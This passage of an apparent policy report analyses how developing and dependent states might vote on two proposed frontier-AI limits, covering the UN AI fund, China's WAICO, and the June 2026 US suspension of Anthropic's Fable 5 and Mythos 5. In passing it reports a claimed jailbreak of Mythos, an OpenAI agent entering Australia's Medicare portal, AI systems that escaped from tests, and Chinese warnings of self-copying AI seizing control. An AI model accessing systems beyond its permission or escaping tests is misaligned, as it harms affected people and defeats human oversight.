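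The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that governments plan three more rounds between January and March and still aim to finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

Here the bargain has kept the rules from taking effect, without tightening or loosening them. The same could happen to Limit A if it were attached to a benefits package. Most non-developer states should accept A without payment, so a package would only let a dispute about money delay it. Negotiators could put A in one agreement and B, with its payments, in another, but frontier states might then sign neither.

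Developing countries also have more to bargain with over pathogens than over AI. A vaccine maker needs samples from the country where an outbreak starts, but OpenAI doesn't need anything comparable from Malawi to train its next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the Nagoya and Cartagena protocols on biological diversity as deals in which poorer countries exchange genetic resources or biosafety for benefits.

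### The UN fund and other AI proposals

In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to provide developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026).

His plan builds on a 2024 recommendation by a UN advisory body. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". For the lowest two tiers, it suggests a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services and paid for by aid, philanthropy or domestic revenue. Progress towards the fund has been slow. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* shows that the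 milestone marked as complete on the UN's tracker was only to submit the report. In July 2026, the South Centre was still asking governments to establish the "proposed" fund.

The $3 billion fund is tiny beside what companies spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI, Tom's Hardware reported that year. At that rate, they spend $3 billion in a day and a half. Venture capitalists put $258.7 billion into AI in 2025, according to OECD figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) estimates that training a single large language model can cost $300–400 million, so the fund would pay for seven to ten such models.

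Other donors offer less. 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* reports that the Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years, mostly for AI in education and health care, and that its chief executive acknowledged this is a small fraction of what technology companies invest in their commercial products. The Biden administration announced a $100 million partnership, Dennis and colleagues note, and China also offers help with capacity-building.

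An estimator can tell whether an offer depends on support for a limit by asking if the recipient would still get the money after voting against it. Under the plans as Guterres and the Gates Foundation described them, the recipient would, so the example estimator should keep her figure at 52%. These offers may make governments better able to take part in talks about thresholds, but don't yet give them a reason to accept one.

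Researchers have suggested larger or more lasting transfers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends public computing centres whose mandates explicitly cover developing countries' needs, with development banks and donors sharing the cost. *Position* (2026) argues that a tax on AI use would let countries without their own AI chips collect revenue. Without such a tax, it argues, these countries would fall further behind those that can tax the computing power and companies on their territory.

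The form of payment can change how strict a state wants Limit A to be. In the earlier model, a state with a benefit of 0.4 and an exposure of 1.2 preferred a ceiling of 1.7. If a share of AI revenue doubles its benefit to 0.8, its preferred ceiling rises to 3.3, because it now earns more whenever models become more capable. A fixed sum of the same value leaves its preferred ceiling at 1.7. Usage taxes are also a poor way to pay for support of Limit B, because B reduces foreign use and therefore the revenue meant to compensate for it. A fixed sum is the better way to buy support for B without weakening support for A.

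### How large the transfer must be

Suppose a country about the size of Malawi produces $12 billion a year. The IMF estimates that after a decade AI would raise African output by 0.2% at current preparedness, or by about 4% with better infrastructure and skills. For this country, those gains would be worth $24 million or $480 million a year. If B halves the benefit, as in the earlier example, the country loses $12 million or $240 million a year.

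Half is probably too much today because most useful tools are well below B's trigger. It becomes more realistic if the trigger stays fixed while ordinary models improve.

The government should accept B if

p·T + S ≥ L

where T is the promised yearly payment, p is the chance that it arrives, S is the value of the extra safety and L is the yearly loss. Let S be $2 million. If the government is certain of being paid, it needs $10 million a year in the first case and $238 million in the second.

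The UN fund could just about cover the first case. Spread over ten years and divided among low-income countries by population, it would give Malawi, which has about 3% of those countries' people, roughly $9 million a year, less than 4% of what the second case requires. The two sides will therefore argue about which case to use, and a payer will prefer the first, in which Malawi's electricity supply doesn't improve.

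A government can't be certain that a promised payment will arrive. Rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but first reached that amount in 2022, by the OECD's count. A government may also trust a large promise less than a small one, because the payer saves more by breaking it. Suppose the government puts the chance of payment at 20/(20 + T), where T is the promised payment in millions of dollars.

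| Promised each year | Chance of payment | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 67% | $6.7 million |
| $20 million | 50% | $10 million |
| $100 million | 17% | $16.7 million |
| $1 billion | 2% | $19.6 million |

In the first case, the payer must now promise $20 million, twice as much as before. In the second, the deal fails however much the payer promises, because the government needs $238 million and the expected payment never reaches $20 million.

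Making payment more certain helps more than promising more money. If donors paid in advance into an account they ran jointly with the recipients, somewhat like the ozone fund, the government might put the chance of payment at 90% whatever the sum, and a promise of $264 million a year would be enough. Malaysia could also protect itself by threatening to stop policing its data centres if the money stopped. Malawi has no such threat to make, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around benefits and then loses them can end up more dependent than before.

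Comparing the headline pledge with the loss from supporting limits is a mistake, because the donor may pay only part of the pledge or pay it late. An analyst can catch this error by checking what share of its earlier pledges the donor paid, and how late.

### Objections to the bargain

Critics object that sharing AI spreads the danger the limit was meant to contain. Sharing nuclear technology had this effect when India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to produce the plutonium for its 1974 test. Dennis and colleagues also point to models of competition in which sharing technology brings a lagging state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided.

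The danger of offering benefits depends on what is shared. Cash and training for nurses don't help anyone break into a network. Access to a model on the developer's own servers is riskier, but the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares this with transferring the model to a licensed organisation in each country of a proposed alliance. That would put the weights in more places where someone could steal them.

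Model access is safer to offer if the developer can withdraw it, but that also gives the recipient less reason to rely on it. Model weights are a more credible offer because nobody can take them back, which also makes them dangerous to share. Money paid in advance avoids both problems, though frontier states have a commercial reason to offer their own companies' services instead.

The other objection is that a government could take the money, sign an agreement containing Limit B and then ignore a local company that hosts forbidden weights. Even the ozone fund did not prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

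A copied file leaves no trace comparable to that of a banned gas in the air, so supporters of bargains can only partly answer the objection by pointing out that the cheating was discovered and stopped. Payers should therefore make payments for B in stages, each after inspectors have checked the data centres that the deal covers, and should still expect some copies to escape. The objection matters much less for Limit A, because only the companies that train frontier models have to comply. Malawi could sign A and do nothing further without weakening it.

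## Allowing for China's diplomacy among developing countries

China already gives developing countries some of the benefits that researchers propose to trade for support of limits, and it hasn't publicly asked for a vote in return. It offers training, free models and membership of an organisation it launched in July 2026. A government that accepts these may come to see AI limits more as China does. An estimator therefore needs to know what China wants, whether it can bring other governments closer to its position, and how far they would have agreed with it anyway.

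### What China offers

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, the Chinese government acknowledged that AI brings hard-to-foresee risks and asked countries to weigh development and security equally. The UN resolution on capacity-building followed in 2024. In July 2025, China published a 13-point action plan, and its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

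A year later Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each developing country. China also plans centres for applying AI with members of groups such as BRICS, ASEAN and the African Union, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*

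China's open-weight models are probably worth much more to these countries than the courses, since companies in India and elsewhere already build on them. But the export licences that China proposed in October would let it withhold the weights of its strongest models.

### Who joined WAICO

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists them all, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Yicai's *外交部* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

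None of these 37 named countries belongs to the EU or the G7. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also missing, although they belong to BRICS. Norway and Malawi are missing too, but all three of Malawi's neighbours (Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia) are included.

China is the only one of the 37 that hosts a frontier developer, so non-developer states formally hold nearly all the votes. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that WAICO's council must first seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended and nobody abstained, 18 votes would be enough. (His figure of 13 votes for the original 29 members should be 14.) China has no veto, but it started the project and hosts the headquarters, so its influence is surely greater than its one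 vote in 38.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China ratified first, and Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). WAICO could therefore start making decisions before most of its signatories can vote on them.

### Safety in the founding agreement

The founders gave WAICO four purposes, according to Magliveras. The first three are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, and close the gap in access to the technology. The fourth is to address AI's risks together and promote safe and trustworthy AI.

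WAICO's six functions, which cover only civilian AI, are more specific:

- matching members' supply and demand
- building capacity
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint science, including an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperation with other international organisations

None of these involves testing dangerous models or deciding when a developer must stop. The third is broad enough for members to adopt something like Limit A one day, but the commitment to open source is hard to reconcile with Limit B's ban on publishing weights.

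Members seem to have joined mainly for access. Kazakhstan's government said it joined to share good practice, build capacity and narrow the technology gap, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. China's foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. A coder should therefore treat a signature as mild evidence against Limit B and leave the signatory's position on Limit A blank.

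### China's own position on catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have described loss of control in stronger terms than the WAICO agreement does. In the *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. A revision a year later made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. OpenAI, by contrast, no longer has a threshold for self-copying. The Chinese framework is guidance, however, and carries no penalties.

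In July 2026 Xi called for greater awareness of AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, combined the same two themes at the Security Council on 23 September. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's "endogenous and derived" risks, meaning those from the technology itself and those from its use, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) reported. He also said technology companies should submit to "regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest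 For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

In the same speech Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead. He also objected to exclusive groups and to pressure on countries to choose sides. Both objections concern access, and the reported passages don't show that China regards warnings of catastrophe as a pretext for holding it back. Fu made much the same complaint on 24 November, when he warned against technological barriers and too broad a view of national security, according to El-Balad's *الصين: على البشرية استخدام التقنيات الناشئة وإدارتها بطريقة مسؤولة*.

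The September speech has mixed results on the four coding questions. Fu referred to risks from the technology itself but, in the reported passages, did not describe a catastrophe. He supported legal regulation but did not name a level of ability or a duty to stop. His objections were about access, and he asked for open-source development and for each country to be free to choose its technology. The speech is therefore clearly against an American version of Limit B and leans only slightly towards Limit A.

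Even that slight lean carried little risk for China, which was unlikely to have to comply with global governance because the United States rejected it at the same meeting. A better test is whether China would let foreign experts decide if Alibaba or DeepSeek may continue training a model, as Limit A requires. Neither Xi nor Fu is reported to have offered that.

### Three ways to move other governments

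China could affect other states' positions through shared wording, through the hope of aid, or through a common interest against export controls.

**Shared wording.** Governments often reuse phrases from earlier texts and can adopt the sponsor's priorities along with them. In July, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Pakistani counterpart that the world must avoid an "intelligence divide", as 吳 reported in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. In September, the prime minister of DR Congo used almost the same words at the UN. But "bridging the AI divide" was also one of the four themes of the UN's Geneva meeting, so both speakers may have adapted a common UN phrase. DR Congo may also not be a WAICO signatory, because the "Congo" on RIA Novosti's list is probably the Republic of the Congo.

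To show that another government borrowed China's language, an analyst needs an unusual phrase that appears in Chinese texts before it appears in that government's. China's usual phrases concern openness, access, and balance between development and security. In a joint text, these phrases would loosen Limit B. They would affect Limit A less, though a drafter who settles for "balance" may never propose a trigger.

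A government that wants a Chinese-funded centre may avoid contradicting China. Whether this tightens or loosens the limits depends on what China wants at the time. At present, the hope of aid encourages governments to oppose American licences, which loosens Limit B. But it could also discourage them from complaining about China's own proposed licences for weights, which would tighten Limit B. Limit A is unaffected as long as China takes no clear position on outside clearance. If China opposed outside clearance, the hope of aid would work against Limit A.

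This effect is probably small for now. Eight training places a year would not win much loyalty, and China doesn't seem to reserve its offers for WAICO members. Financial Express names India among the countries due to get cooperation centres, although India hasn't joined.

The American chip rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The first three had joined WAICO four months earlier. They now share China's interest in opposing export controls, and therefore in opposing Limit B. This opposition would affect Limit A only if negotiators put both limits in one agreement.

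However, this common interest is not Chinese influence. Malaysia would object to needing a licence for chips even without Chinese diplomacy. An estimate that already includes Malaysia's material interests should not reduce its support for Limit B again because Malaysia "sides with China". If Malaysia's predicted position stays the same when China is removed from the explanation, Chinese influence did not contribute to it and should not be counted.

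### Did members change after joining?

If WAICO membership makes governments less willing to accept limits, members' willingness should have fallen after July 2026. The next table compares some members with non-members.

| State | WAICO | Before the July signing | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Founder | Warned of a "technological monopoly" in 2025 | Took calls for slower development seriously; warned of "gatekeeping" |
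| South Africa | Founder | Signed in Paris but not in New Delhi | Signed the Finnish and Norwegian call |
| Kenya | Founder | Signed all four summit texts | Signed the call |
| Kazakhstan | Founder | Joined an American-led technology group in June | Signed the call |
| Türkiye | Not a named member | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul but not in New Delhi | Signed the call |
| Nigeria | Not a named member | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul but not in New Delhi | Rejected "paranoia" |

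Pakistan complained about monopoly ten months before it signed, so WAICO cannot have caused the complaint. The other three founders in the table joined WAICO and two months later supported mandatory testing of frontier models. Zambia, also a founder, abstained in November on Russia's resolution on civilian AI, which China supported. At least some members evidently feel free to disagree with China.

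Three of the five developing countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call are founding signatories of WAICO. These founders make up about 27% of all developing countries. Even if membership made no difference, three or more of the five would be founders about one time in eight, so this is hardly evidence that WAICO makes governments stricter.

There is too little evidence to measure China's influence in either direction. The organisation is four months old and has no record of decisions to study. Its members also chose to join, and countries that already agreed with China were probably more likely to do so. Any difference between members and non-members could therefore reflect that earlier agreement rather than China's influence.

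A better design would compare changes in similar countries, such as Zambia and Malawi. Suppose 40% of Zambia's statements on AI opposed access limits before July and 60% did afterwards, while Malawi's share rose from 35% to 50%. Zambia's share rose by 20 points and Malawi's by 15, so at most 5 points could be attributed to WAICO. With only ten statements from each country in each period, recoding one statement would change that country's share by 10 points, so the 5-point difference would be meaningless. The analyst would need dozens of statements per country, and few poor countries have made that many.

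The example estimator should leave her figure at 52%, because she already counted the signatures of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan when she considered the Finnish and Norwegian call.

### Does China dilute limits or make them acceptable?

Critics see WAICO as a way to weaken limits. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN. On this view, developing countries will spend their limited diplomatic time on training and interoperability, and China will then present their agreement as support for its own approach. The functions listed in the founding agreement fit this reading well.

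Supporters reply that a government that distrusts Washington is more likely to accept a limit it helped write. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The agreement describes an organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026).

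China has also taken a step that could help Limit A. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July a Chinese research academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. Costa Rica had complained that countries with the most computing power influence who may certify a model as safe. If experts from Kenya or Brazil learned to test frontier models through such a project, more outsiders would be available to clear those models under Limit A.

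The critics describe what the founders wrote more accurately, but the supporters may prove right about how members use it. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. If one of its first technical standards defined a dangerous ability and required an independent test, that would support the second reading. A standard for making AI products work together would have no bearing on Limit A.

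American diplomacy also promotes AI growth, so it is not a neutral baseline for judging China's. Tanner and colleagues report that in June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement came out of a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains, which Kazakhstan joined weeks before it joined WAICO. If a developing country neglects catastrophic risk after signing both texts, China's diplomacy is at most part of the explanation.

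### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

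The two governments could agree on a threshold more effectively than any larger group, though a channel and a series of talks do not amount to one. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If both accepted Limit A, it would cover most frontier developers and remove each side's main objection, that a rival could go on training during the pause.

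Other states would benefit from the extra safety but would have no say in the trigger or in who clears the models. They might not hear about dangerous incidents either. Australia waited twelve weeks to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not by itself have shortened that wait.

The two governments might also agree on Limit B, since each has already tried or proposed to license foreigners' access to its models. For Norway and Malawi, that would be worse than American licences alone, because Chinese open models would no longer be an alternative. WAICO's members could ask China to show them any draft agreement before signing it. They would learn from China's response whether their membership gives them a say in rules for Chinese companies.

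## Allowing for dependence on American and Chinese technology

American and Chinese companies supply most AI, so few governments have much choice about where theirs comes from. A government that relies on these companies may vote as the supplier's home country wishes, for fear of losing access. It may also want limits on a supplier it cannot control. These two motives can push its vote on Limit A in opposite directions, so an estimator has to judge which is stronger.

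### What each layer leaves exposed

A country's technology stack is the chips, cloud services, models and applications that its AI use depends on. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run advanced models. According to the UN scientific panel, all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Cloud services are just as concentrated. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Oxford University researchers had found large AI data centres in only 32 countries, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

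The strongest closed models are American, and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese. Applications come from a wider range of countries, because local firms write many of them. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had about 18% of the chatbot market in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe in 2025.

These shares overstate a supplier's hold on a country if the product keeps working after the supplier withdraws.

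| Layer | Main foreign suppliers | What happens after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American | Installed chips keep running, but expansion stops |
| Cloud services | American, then Chinese | Service can stop at once |
| Closed models | American | Service can stop at once |
| Open-weight models | Mostly Chinese | Downloaded copies keep running, but updates stop |
| Applications | American, Chinese and local | Depends on how fast the maker can switch models |

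By this measure Malawi is less exposed than India, because so few Malawians use frontier models. But Malawi could not build a replacement, and it depends more on foreign aid, which a supplier's government can also cut.

### What the American export programme asks of buyers

The most direct way to influence a government is to put a condition in a supply deal. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group of companies to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model.

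An American company may instead package a foreign open-weight model, but not one from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. A package could therefore qualify with a Mistral model but not with a DeepSeek one. Companies from these countries cannot take part, even as subcontractors or local partners. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country.

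By the end of June, groups of companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports. The chosen groups can get diplomatic support, help finding finance and faster review of export licences, but they are not guaranteed a licence.

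The programme's rules don't require a buyer's government to take any position on AI limits, but they favour proposals for markets where American pressure could decide whether buyers choose American technology or a rival's. Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which all joined WAICO, could expect attention.

### Two national deals

In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a very large AI campus that would use American chips. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. They also promised to align their national security rules further with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

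Malaysia went further in an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, in which it agreed to align with American export controls and make sure its companies did not undermine them. Whatever happens to the agreement in later tariff disputes, a clause like this would oblige a government to help enforce Limit B. The United States still applied its November 2026 chip rule to Malaysia despite the agreement.

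Neither deal's published terms cover training, outside clearance or votes at the UN. Written conditions therefore mainly affect Limit B, and any pressure over Limit A would have to come from something less visible, such as fear of losing access.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

That fear became more realistic on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide to comply with the Commerce Department's order, which covered even the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

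In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official explained that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got round its safeguards. The official also said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any such technique. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

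India had gained access to Mythos only weeks earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that a few Indian companies and government agencies were testing the model for cyber defence. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes disruption to developers, security firms and other businesses. One executive estimated that fixing a software flaw would again take Indian firms weeks instead of hours. Another thought losing Mythos was a setback but losing Fable hardly mattered. Both run Indian security companies, so they know the work but may also gain from a shift to domestic suppliers.

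Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO gained access to Mythos on 2 June and lost it ten days later.

The direct damage was probably modest. Fable was three days old, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, so few foreign systems could have depended on it, and most users could go back to an older model. But customers now had to plan for a cut-off that might come without warning and last much longer. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order showed the export programme's strategy was no longer relevant to decision-makers. An industry adviser in the same article thought the order might be a one-off.

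### How other governments responded

The European Commission objected to the restriction but acknowledged the danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes its spokesman as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission also said the models raised serious cybersecurity concerns that someone had to address. A coder should mark the first remark as opposition to a limit on access. The second acknowledges a risk but supports no particular limit, so the coder should leave the code for development blank.

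An Indian official told Das and Aryan that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels, and predicted that the lasting harm would be to Anthropic's revenue. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government also began work on domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

Much of this was under way before the June suspension, which strengthened the case for it. Earlier that month, the Commission had published its proposal for a law to protect Europe's access to important AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects.

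Its effect may still outlast the order. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. The US government responded with more transparency and new safeguards, but distrust persisted. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States.

### Whether aid and trade change UN votes

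Research on foreign aid offers the best available measure of what a powerful state will pay for votes. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received before, during and after their two-year terms on the council. American aid rose by 59% during a term, or roughly $16 million for a typical member, and UN aid rose by 8%. The increases were larger in years with important votes. This shows that the United States values such votes, but it doesn't show that the aid changed any of them.

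*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid led recipients to vote with the United States more often, especially when it came as grants or general support for a government's budget. It found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors.

Ties to China show a similar association. *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2013) found that African and Latin American countries that traded more with China moved closer to its foreign policy. Researchers at AidData, a group that tracks Chinese aid, estimated that an African country that voted with China 10% more often would receive 86% more aid. That aid may be a reward for countries that already agreed with China.

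Open threats have a mixed record. After Yemen voted in 1990 against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, the United States cut aid to Yemen by about $70 million. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted to criticise his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The UN General Assembly still passed the resolution by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. Egypt and Jordan, both large recipients of American aid, voted for it.

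These findings apply only partly to AI. A donor can raise one country's aid by a tenth, but access to a model is harder to adjust in small steps, and companies lose sales when their government withholds access as punishment. The Security Council results also concern one of fifteen votes on decisions that can bind every state, so one of 193 votes on a recommendation should be worth far less than $16 million.

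The votes on AI so far suggest that American pressure has been either weak or unsuccessful. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointment of the UN scientific panel's members, although nearly all the governments in favour use American technology. Washington would care more about a binding version of Limit A, so it might press harder.

### Limiting a supplier, or replacing it

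Dependence can also make a government want stricter limits on what its suppliers do. If a government accepts Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's argument for having a say in training and testing, it should support Limit A and ask for its own experts to be among the outsiders who clear a model.

The Emirates fit this pattern. They need American licences for their chips, yet their leaders signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing in September. The leaders of Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands signed it too. Tanner and colleagues report that these three countries joined the American-led Pax Silica group in June, along with six others and the EU. Costa Rica also joined then, less than two weeks before its representative complained in Geneva about the influence of countries with the most computing power. These ties did not stop the governments from asking for more control over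 frontier AI. However, the leaders who signed the call cited AI systems that had escaped from tests, not the June suspension, so dependence may have had little to do with their decision.

The more common reaction to the suspension was to look for a replacement. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to use smaller open-source models from India and China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and talent to build frontier models together. They concede that such a partnership would not favour safety by default.

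How a country replaces its supplier affects which limit it has reason to oppose. A country that moves to downloaded models gains a reason to oppose Limit B's ban on publishing weights, because those copies protect it if it is cut off again. A country that joins a frontier project becomes a developer state if the project succeeds, and Limit A then restrains its own laboratory. Resentment of a supplier can therefore lead a country to support Limit A in 2026 and oppose it a few years later.

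### India under both effects

India relies on closed American models and on Chinese open-weight ones, so it could face pressure from both countries.

| | Limit A | Limit B |
|---|---|---|
| India's interest, leaving dependence aside | For, while its own models are far below the trigger | Strongly against |
| Fear of American retaliation | Towards abstaining | Towards seeking an exemption quietly |
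| Fear of losing Chinese models | Little effect | Towards silence about China's own proposed licences |
| Wish to control suppliers | Towards support, if Indian experts help clear models | Little effect |
| Wish to replace suppliers | Towards opposition, as Indian models improve | Towards firmer opposition, above all to the ban on publishing weights |

Local companies would add to some of these pressures. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, announced a partnership with Anthropic days before the order, with licences for 50,000 of its staff. It has a commercial reason to oppose licences for foreign users, and perhaps to worry about the delays that Limit A would cause. There is no public sign that it has lobbied on either. Das and Aryan do report that Indian officials and companies had together asked Anthropic for wider access, so in this case they lobbied the supplier.

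India might also have to rely on others' judgement of the danger. Anthropic says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. When the American government and Anthropic then disagreed about the risk, a government without such testers could only choose which of them to believe. The export programme could increase this reliance, since its packages include the security measures as well as the model.

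Even a small risk of American retaliation might change India's vote on Limit A. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that adoption is worth 100 to India and there is a 1% chance that its vote decides the result. The expected gain from voting in favour is then 1. If there is a 5% chance that the United States would respond by restricting access, and India would lose 40 as a result, the expected loss is 2, and India should abstain even though it wants the limit to pass. If thirty other governments also voted in favour, the United States would find it harder to single out India. If that lowered the chance of retaliation to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 0.8, and India should vote in favour.

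Pressure is more likely to change India's demands on Limit B than its opinion of it. India could seek an exemption from AI licences like the one it won from the nuclear suppliers' rules. A coalition against Limit B would then lose one of its largest members, while countries such as Malawi would still need licences.

### Telling pressure from conviction

A dependent government that says nothing about its supplier's policy may agree with it, fear the consequences of objecting, or have no view. If half of all dependent governments agree with American policy, and 80% of those that agree and 60% of those that disagree stay silent, a silent government has a 57% chance of agreeing, barely more than the original 50%. Malawi's silence in June would be even weaker evidence, because few Malawians are likely to have used either model.

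Dates are the easiest evidence to check, as they were for WAICO's members. If a government changed its position within weeks of a supply deal or a threat, and similar countries that faced neither did not change theirs, pressure is the more likely explanation. A position that puts access to technology at risk, like the Emirates' signature, is better evidence of conviction than one that pleases the supplier.

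The example estimator's 52% already accounts for the recorded votes and signatures discussed here, so she should not change it. She would learn more by comparing a government's public and private statements. If India's private written comments on a draft supported outside clearance and its delegation then abstained in a recorded vote, that would suggest pressure, especially if its official explanation avoided the subject of safety. If India raised the same objections in private as in public, it probably meant them.

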